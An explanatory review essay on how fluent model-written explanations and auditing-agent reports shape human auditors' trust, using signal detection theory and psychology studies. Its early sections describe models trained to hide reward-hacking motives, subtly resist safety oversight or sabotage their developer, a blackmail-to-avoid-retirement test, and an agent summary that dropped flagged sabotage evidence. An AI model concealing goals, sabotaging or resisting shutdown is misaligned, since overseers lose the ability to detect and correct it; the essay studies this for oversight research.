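# How fluent machine-written explanations affect human auditors' trust and error detection

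## What do auditors read, and what would well-placed trust look like?

Auditors of a language model investigate whether it is safe and behaves as its developers say it does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text. Developers routinely test them by setting tasks and scoring the answers. But a model can give good answers for bad reasons, so auditors try to find the reasons. They talk to the model at length, search its training data if they have access, and examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Much of what they read about those numbers is prose written by other models.

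Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game, a test in which auditors look for a behaviour that somebody trained into a model on purpose, so that, unlike in a real audit, the right answer is known. Anthropic taught one of its models that reward models (the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training) have 52 exploitable flaws, all of them fictional. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. Further training taught the model to exploit most of the flaws and never to admit why. Four teams of researchers who knew none of this then investigated the model. Each team had to explain one odd behaviour and list other behaviours with the same cause.

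### Four kinds of machine-written text

The shortest texts an auditor reads are feature labels. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, called an activation, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits an activation into a few active features. A person or a model then looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label of a few words. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of which subtly push back against safety oversight when AI policy comes up. On fifty general-purpose prompts, the most active features in one such model included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". Each label is a claim that the feature responds to text on that subject. The claim would be false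 if the feature responded just as strongly to, say, company bylaws that the labeller never looked at. Neither label describes the model's opinion of regulation. The auditing agent on this case, an AI model doing an auditor's work, guessed that the model had unusual opinions and designed further questions to find out. An auditor who skipped those questions could reach a wrong conclusion about the model's opinions even if the labels were accurate.

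Free-text readings describe a whole activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this with a pair of models: one turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's reading described a playful verse heading for a punchline about a rabbit. The model's next line did end in "rabbit". The interesting claim is that the activation already held the planned rhyme, and it would be false if the NLA had only guessed a rabbit from the carrot, as any reader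 might.

The researchers tested this by changing the rabbit in the reading to a mouse, converting the edited text back into numbers and nudging the model's activation in that direction. With a strong enough nudge, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. Readings from the same poem also mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. This is a confabulation, a specific and confident claim with no basis in what it describes. Nothing in the wording distinguished it from the well-supported claim about the rhyme.

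A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic. In one test, a fictional employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model wrote in its trace, "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", and reasoned that refusing might win it trust. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would. The trace amounts to a claim about the model's motive, which would be false if something else had caused the refusal.

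Traces can also mislead by leaving things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a staged scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid its own retirement. The model declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test, but the NLA readings included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so an auditor cannot check which text is right. The NLA has indirect support, since its readings mentioned evaluation more often on test material than on ordinary traffic.

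Finally, auditors read reports by auditing agents, which summarize work that no human has time to read. In the sabotage experiment, an agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a summary report for each model. For two of the three saboteurs, the report did not flag sabotage. An auditor would naturally take such a report to mean that the agent had found little. In fact, the agent's notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of notes into one summary. A human auditor who went back to the highest-scoring conversations sorted all five models in the game correctly within two hours. An agent's report can also contain errors by design. In AuditBench, the agent ends its work with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues count the run as a success if any one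 of them is right, so a human who received the list would still have to find the right guess.

### Fluency, plausibility and faithfulness

Fluency is how easy a text is to read, whether or not it is true. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what caused the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers routinely failed to distinguish such properties. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

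The chocolate model illustrates the difference. When auditors asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. The reply is fluent, and fairly plausible to someone who has tasted chocolate in a savoury sauce, but it is unfaithful. Anthropic's researchers could say so with some confidence because they had trained the real motive into the model, and because switching the features for reward-model flaws on and off showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

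Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that during NLA training, the readings grew more informative on tests with known answers while their writing quality steadily fell. An auditor who took polish as a sign of truth would have preferred the earlier, less informative versions. The readings' tidy format, short paragraphs under bold headings, comes from the model-written summaries used to start the training.

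Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful reader cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so when people rate explanations they are rating plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the punctuation highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would be a false statement about what the model used.

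This seems right about reading alone, but auditors can do more than read. They can check whether a quoted line occurs in the prompt, and they can test a claim about a planned rhyme by tampering with the plan and seeing whether the result matches what the claim predicts. These checks are still proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since any account short enough to read leaves out most of the computation. To call an account true or false, auditors have to pick a particular claim in it and decide how much error makes that claim wrong.

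### Why an answer is right, and what the model did

Most experiments on explanations give people a different task from an auditor's. In a typical one, a participant sees a case, an AI's recommendation and some reasons for it, and decides whether the recommendation is correct. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies and found that every measure of understanding concerned the task (the correct answer f(x) to an input x), the model (its answer g(x)) or the model's errors (the inputs for which f(x) ≠ g(x)). The most common measure was how well the person and the AI did together on the task. That suits doctors and loan officers, who want to know f, but auditors want to know g and where it differs from f.

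An auditor of internals also wants to know why a model gives its answers, because two models can give the same answer on every test for different reasons and may then differ on a case that nobody tested. "Chocolate adds depth of flavour" is an argument for the recipe, and might even be a good one, but judging it as cooking advice doesn't tell the auditor whether it explains the model's answer.

The same paper shows theoretically that explanations derived from a model can by themselves improve a person's grasp of what the model will do, but can improve their grasp of the task or of the model's errors only if they bring some intuition about the task. In the paper's experiments, participants deprived of such intuitions agreed with the model more often. Auditors may be worse placed than the participants in these studies, because hardly anyone has intuitions about what a model's fortieth layer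 should contain in the way that a loan officer has intuitions about loans. However, auditors also have more time, better tools and a professional reason to be suspicious. No published controlled experiment seems to have settled the question by giving human auditors explanations of model internals with planted errors.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an AI, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI systems. By its definitions, a person over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. Her trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right. If a tool is right about the theme of a text nine times in ten but about names and quotations only half the time, a user with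 calibrated trust will believe it about themes and check the names and quotations.

Auditors can rely on explanations to different degrees. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA readings mainly as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by other means. An auditor who tests a false reading may lose an afternoon, but it is a more serious mistake to copy that reading into the verdict, or to stop looking because a reading was reassuring.

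All this is harder to measure than to define. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, regardless of whether it was right. Twenty used a two-step procedure in which people commit to an answer, see the advice, and may then change their answer. This separates people who were persuaded from people who agreed all along. It works less well for an auditor, who has no initial opinion about a list of numbers.

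### Separating sensitivity from readiness to object

Signal detection theory offers a measure that needs no first opinion. Psychologists use it to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. For an auditor, the signal is that an account is false. Flagging a false account is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and flagging a true account is a false alarm.

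Imagine that each account gives the auditor some impression of wrongness, which varies from account to account along a bell curve. False accounts seem wrong more strongly on average, so their curve lies further to the right. The auditor flags everything beyond some cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from rates that an experimenter can count:

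d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. An auditor with a d′ of 0 cannot tell true from false. A positive c means an auditor is reluctant to flag.

In an invented example, an auditor reads 100 true and 100 false accounts in a terse display and flags 70 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones. Her d′ is about 1.05 and her c is 0. She then reads an equivalent set in flowing prose and flags 50 false accounts and 15 true ones. Since z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, her d′ is about 1.04 and her c about 0.52. She tells true from false about as well as before, but she is less willing to flag accounts, so she misses 50 false ones instead of 30. The last row of the table adds another invented display.

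| Display | False accounts flagged | False accounts missed | True accounts flagged | Accounts accepted, of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 70 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Fluent | 50 | 50 | 15 | 135 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Annotated | 60 | 40 | 5 | 135 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely changes between terse and fluent accounts, falling from 140 correct judgements to 135. The agreement rate rises from 100 acceptances to 135, but the annotated display produces the same 135 with nearly twice the sensitivity. An auditor who accepted about two in three accounts at random would also accept close to 135, with no sensitivity at all. A trust rating is even less informative, because it is one number for the whole tool and is unrelated to which accounts were false.

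A higher criterion can be the right one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule: flag an account when the evidence makes falsehood more likely than truth by a factor of at least

β* = [P(true) / P(false)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

where the evidence counts before any allowance for how common false accounts are. With two equal bell curves, a criterion c corresponds to a factor of e raised to the power d′ × c, which for the fluent display is about 1.7. If true accounts outnumbered false ones by 1.7 to 1 and the stakes on both sides were equal, the auditor would be flagging at exactly the right point. In the example the numbers are even, so her reluctance costs her something. It would cost more if the stakes on false accounts were twice as high, as they might be when the account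 in question is "this model has no hidden goal". Her best c would then be about −0.67, well to the other side of neutral.

Experiments have found such shifts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion (c) by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The signal was the presence of the theme, so a lower criterion means more readiness to see a theme and does not directly measure readiness to reject a false explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. This is a little worrying because specialists' knowledge may not protect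 them from the shift, though all the participants were lay people.

More elaborate explanations can also make auditors more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, each with a more or less detailed account of how another AI had verified it. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, and the models caught nearly all of the wrong ones at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

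## Why does a fluent explanation feel like a true one?

Benk and Miller's participants became more inclined to give one particular answer without getting better at the task. Psychologists have found several ways the form of a text can have this effect on readers, and some ways it can also make them worse at telling good explanations from bad. Most participants in these psychology studies were students or online workers, and the topics included cities, photocopiers and zippers, so applying the results to auditors takes some guesswork.

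### Ease of reading

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether they were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and the rest in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance, and the easier ones true more often than chance. From the answers of 229 participants, they concluded that ease of reading affects judgements of truth even when readers haven't seen the statements before.

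The effect is small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and is not the d′ of signal detection. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to take in, and has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 70 studies and put the effect of repetition at 0.49. This may matter to auditors, who can see the same claim in a feature label, a free-text reading and then an agent's report. By the third time, the claim will feel familiar, even if all three texts share one mistake.

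Ease of reading should mainly shift an auditor's criterion, c. In the colour experiment, the students could learn nothing about geography from the colour. If polish is equally uninformative, an auditor would accept polished accounts a little more often whether they were true or false. That would raise c and leave d′, the ability to tell true accounts from false ones, unchanged. Researchers could test this by giving auditors polished and clumsy versions of the same accounts. If auditors accepted both equally often, the colour experiment would be a poor guide to how they judge explanations. Polish might even help auditors find errors, because prose that is easier to read leaves them more attention for the claims. A confident tone could have a separate effect, even in clumsy prose.

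### Reasons without content

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked each of 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and others a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people given no reason agreed, compared with 93% given the empty reason and 94% given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the rates were 24%, 24% and 42%.

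The popular claim that people will accept any sentence with "because" in it is much too strong. In Ellen Langer and colleagues' photocopier study, only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the 33-point gain from the empty reason had a standard error of 14 points, and that the gain over small and large favours together was only 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, failed to reproduce the result in two experiments with 42 and 96 people. Folkes also found that people gave way less often to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is reasonable but hard to refute.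 Key and colleagues later repeated the request with 129 students, according to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), and those who enjoyed hard thinking gave way as often as the rest.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a mock diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Empty and real explanations produced similar trust ratings, typically about a point higher on a five-point scale than no explanation. Four people in each group that received explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that received none.

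With ten people per group, this is only suggestive. Chance alone would split four salad-eaters that unevenly between two groups about 9% of the time. The "empty" explanation of the lunch also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who followed it said they wanted the best result, so they may have been responding to the explanation's content.

Bad explanations can also make people trust an AI less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than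 with none.

An account of a model's internals might give an empty reason, such as "the model refused because its refusal features were active". An auditor who treats this like a real reason has no sensitivity to that kind of flaw. The copier results suggest that she would be more likely to accept it while skimming hundreds of feature labels than when her acceptance commits her to something, such as approving a model for release. If auditors rejected circular accounts just as often when little depended on them, that would count against this explanation. Even if they accepted more of them, the effort of checking would be a rival explanation, since skimming also avoids that effort.

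### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they had people rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items work. Participants' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People were less overconfident about their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes. Warning people that they would have to explain the items reduced the drop but did not eliminate it, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Other researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

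One likely cause is that people mistake knowing what a thing does, or what its parts are called, for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Feature labels are names of parts, so an auditor who reads that a feature for "AI governance and oversight" is active may feel that she knows why the model answers as it does without knowing how the feature affects the answer.

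*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that reproduced the drop in self-rated understanding, but the drop was small (Cohen's d between 0.11 and 0.20). People also lowered their ratings of how well they understood zippers after explaining something else, such as how snow forms. Ratings fell a little even after people copied out a description of a bedroom (0.13 and 0.08 in the two experiments that tried this). Some of the drop therefore comes from rating oneself a second time.

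Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people reading explanations of an AI. The AI estimated the risk that borrowers would default, and a coloured table showed how much each fact about a borrower raised or lowered the estimate. The 107 online workers rated their understanding of the AI at an average of 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. Their ratings changed little after they wrote down what they had understood, or after they tried to predict the AI's output for new borrowers. They answered an average of 2.66 of eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their scores, their average rating fell to 3.64, below where it had started.

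Another 40 people, who were supervised by a moderator and took longer, lowered their ratings from 4.60 to 3.95 right after writing their explanations. Both groups saw the coloured table before the test, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt their predictions. The results suggest that people who work quickly and alone may not notice how little they understand until somebody marks their answers.

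For auditors, the main danger is probably stopping too early. An auditor who feels she understands a false account may skip the test that would have exposed it, even if the feeling doesn't make the account seem truer. She then has less evidence for telling true accounts from false ones, so her sensitivity falls. If auditors are prone to this illusion of understanding, they should rate their understanding highly after reading and lower their ratings once they see how badly they predict the model. If their ratings already matched their ability to predict, their prediction scores would not surprise them and there would be no illusion.

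### Irrelevant neuroscience

Explaining a model's behavior by its internals is most like explaining a person's behavior by their brain. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of well-known findings in psychology, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some participants read versions that added an irrelevant remark about the brain. On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 people without training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations −0.73 on average without the remark and 0.16 with it. The remark barely changed the average rating of the good explanations, which was 0.86 without it and 0.90 with it.

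With the remark added, the gap between the ratings of good and bad explanations shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. If both ratings had risen equally, readers would have become more generous but still told the explanations apart as well as before. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than judgments of truth, but the smaller gap looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a shift in criterion. Students on a neuroscience course were also susceptible, while experts were not.

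The effect has held up, though in a weaker form. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists one exact replication and two with new materials, all of which confirmed it. Across 60 experiments, the average effect is mild and the results vary considerably. Irrelevant neuroscience affects readers' satisfaction and their sense of understanding more than it affects verdicts in mock trials. According to The Field Guide, a preregistered replication led by Väth (2024) found that the effect was modest and that readers were better at telling good explanations from bad than the 2008 results had suggested.

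The evidence that pictures of brains make explanations more persuasive is much weaker. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that students found a science story more persuasive with a brain scan beside it. Robert Michael and colleagues tried ten times to reproduce this and found an effect close to zero across nearly 2,000 people, according to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013).

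An account of a model's internals might include a similar remark, such as "the model added chocolate because it favours chocolate, as activity in its fortieth layer confirms". Auditors who resemble Weisberg's lay readers will find this circular account more satisfying because it mentions a layer, while a similar mention will make a sound account little more satisfying. The parallel would fail if the mention helped both accounts equally or made auditors suspicious. It could well fail for people who work with activations every day, since they may recognise that the remark explains nothing, as the neuroscientists did. But Benk and Miller's results suggest that their knowledge might not protect them from a shift in criterion.

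### When fluency is a fair cue

It is often reasonable to take fluency as a sign of truth, since people who know their subject can often explain it clearly. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people do this because they have learned that fluency and truth tend to go together. If the habit is learned, readers should be able to unlearn it. Unkelbach trained participants on statements that varied in colour contrast, where the ones that were easier to read tended to be false. Participants then took fluency as a sign of falsehood, and they also trusted repeated statements less, though the training had not used repetition. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, found the habit harder to reverse when the training used repetition instead of colour. This is a problem for auditors, who may read the same claim many times.

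How much a preference for fluent text reduces an auditor's accuracy depends on whether the fluent accounts are the true ones. The hypothetical auditor in the previous section flagged 70% of false accounts and 30% of true ones in a terse display, but only 50% and 15% in flowing prose. Suppose she now reads a mix of terse and fluent accounts and flags each style at the same rates as before.

| Accounts written in fluent prose | False accounts flagged | True accounts flagged | d′ for the whole set |
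|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the false and half of the true | 60% | 22.5% | 1.01 |
| All of the false and none of the true | 50% | 30% | 0.52 |
| None of the false and all of the true | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |

Her habit is the same in every row. Her sensitivity was 1.05 on terse accounts alone, and it hardly changes when fluency is unrelated to truth. It halves when only the false accounts are fluent and rises by about half when only the true ones are.

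It isn't clear which row comes closest to real accounts of a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' readings became more informative during training as their writing got worse, which hints that polished writing can be a bad sign, at least when comparing versions of one tool. An auditor could learn this from feedback, as Unkelbach's participants did. An auditing game can provide that feedback, but after a real audit she may never find out which accounts were false.

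## Do explanations make people accept wrong AI advice?

In an experiment, researchers know which AI advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept the wrong advice. Most of the experiments on explanations date from about 2018 to 2023, before language models commonly wrote the explanations. Explanations then were usually highlighted words, a heat map laid over an image, or the weights a simple model gave to each fact about a case. Researchers hoped that when the advice was wrong, people would see bad reasons in the explanation and reject the advice.

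### Highlighted words and short arguments

In early studies, people often made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, participants judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. Anything that persuaded people to agree with such an AI would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood it.

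Bansal's team therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were favourable, and the rest answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. One group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law-school questions, a researcher prepared an argument of at most two sentences for the AI's answer, in the same tone whether the answer was right or wrong.

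Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% with highlights added. But on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A pilot study had shown the same pattern, though the team tested only the differences in overall accuracy for significance. People accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice, as they would if they had become more reluctant to reject advice without getting better at recognizing when it was wrong.

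An unchanged average is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and explanations raise people's accuracy by G points on those cases and lower it by L points on the rest. Then

change in overall accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

In the review tasks, the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews (*a* = 0.84), so a gain of one point on those 42 would cancel out a loss of more than five points on the other eight in the average. An auditor's job is largely to catch false accounts, so *L*, the loss when the AI is wrong, matters much more than the average.

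The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants learned to ignore the AI. The law-school questions were hard, and checking the arguments for them took work. Only 2% of participants on that task said they had used the explanations to check the AI, compared with 17% on the reviews.

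### Seeing how the model works

If a model is simple enough, showing people how it works can serve as the explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four preregistered experiments on New York apartment prices with 3,800 online workers. A model predicted each price by multiplying facts about the apartment by fixed weights and adding up the results. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

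The first experiment ended with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because of the bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. People who saw the weights of a model that used only two facts were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it in one sense, but they weren't better at noticing when the output was absurd.

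Misplaced trust does not seem to explain this, because on ordinary apartments the people who saw that simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than others followed a more complicated model whose weights were hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd mix of rooms. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they met the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them do worse. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when the warning was shown.

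In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who knew the weights guessed higher, which may have raised their own estimates. But the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step, so the guesses can't fully explain it.

All of this evidence comes from laypeople assessing a few unusual apartments, but it suggests how an explanation could do harm without persuading anyone. An auditor reading a page of feature labels has less attention left for the transcript, where the model may have done something plainly odd.

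### Clinicians and a biased model

Specialists might do better, since they know what a good reason looks like. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw three predictions from a standard AI model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw images marking the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

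The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the images explaining the biased models' decisions clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These images should have exposed the bad models if any explanation can.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

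| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions by themselves caused most of the loss in accuracy. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 points of it (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so their true effect could be a modest improvement, nothing, or a slight worsening. This result is disappointing, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations make people accept more wrong advice. One possible reason the explanations didn't clearly help is that a mark over a bone shows which part of the image influenced the model, but clinicians still have to work out how it affected the prediction.

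Heat maps have added little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Harm, or just no help?

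Pooled evidence mostly suggests that explanations don't help people perform better with AI advice. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI advice outperformed people alone by 0.62 when the advice came with an explanation and by 0.65 when it didn't. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Explanations made no statistically significant difference in either comparison.

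Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That may be sensible if the goal is better decisions on average. But their analysis pools cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, which could hide the trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found. It also compares results across experiments that differed in many other ways.

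Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025) found that people classified cases better with help from an AI that gave explanations than without it, but that the explanations weren't the main reason. A larger pooled analysis from 2026 compared AI advice with and without explanations across 7,706 participants, and also found that explanations added only small gains. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements, so even these small gains are a little doubtful.

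The newest result is also the most favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, Vaccaro's team examined many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons. They treat the result as a description of the studies and a source of hypotheses, since experiments with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better models. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that explanations lower performance in general.

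*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) used data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. This is consistent with no average gain in accuracy, because people may place the extra trust in wrong advice as well as right advice.

The general claim that explanations make people accept wrong advice is too strong. Explaining the AI's answer had this effect on two of Bansal's three tasks, but the clinicians showed no clear change. Bad explanations can even make people trust the AI less, as Nourani and colleagues found with an image classifier and Spillner and colleagues found in a task about Eurovision winners. There is much better support for the weaker claim that explanations don't protect people against wrong advice.

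### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the main reply to these discouraging results. They think people overrely on AI partly by choice. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so they check only if checking seems worth it. On this view, earlier explanations failed because they didn't save enough effort. Assessing an argument about a law-school question takes about as much work as answering the question, so people who would have accepted the AI's answer without the argument still accept it.

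The paper has no formula for this, but a simple one captures the idea. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, as the person sees it, B is what she gains by catching an error, and K is the cost of a check that always works, she should check when

p × B > K

Explanations help if they lower K. They can also do harm if they lower p without good reason, for instance by sounding convincing.

Vasconcelos's team tested the theory in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error.

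In the first study, showing the path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve by themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the theory, because tracing a path saves far more work in a large maze. But the theory also predicted a reduction in medium-sized mazes, and the researchers found none. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but researchers could explain away almost any result like this unless they measured the effort separately.

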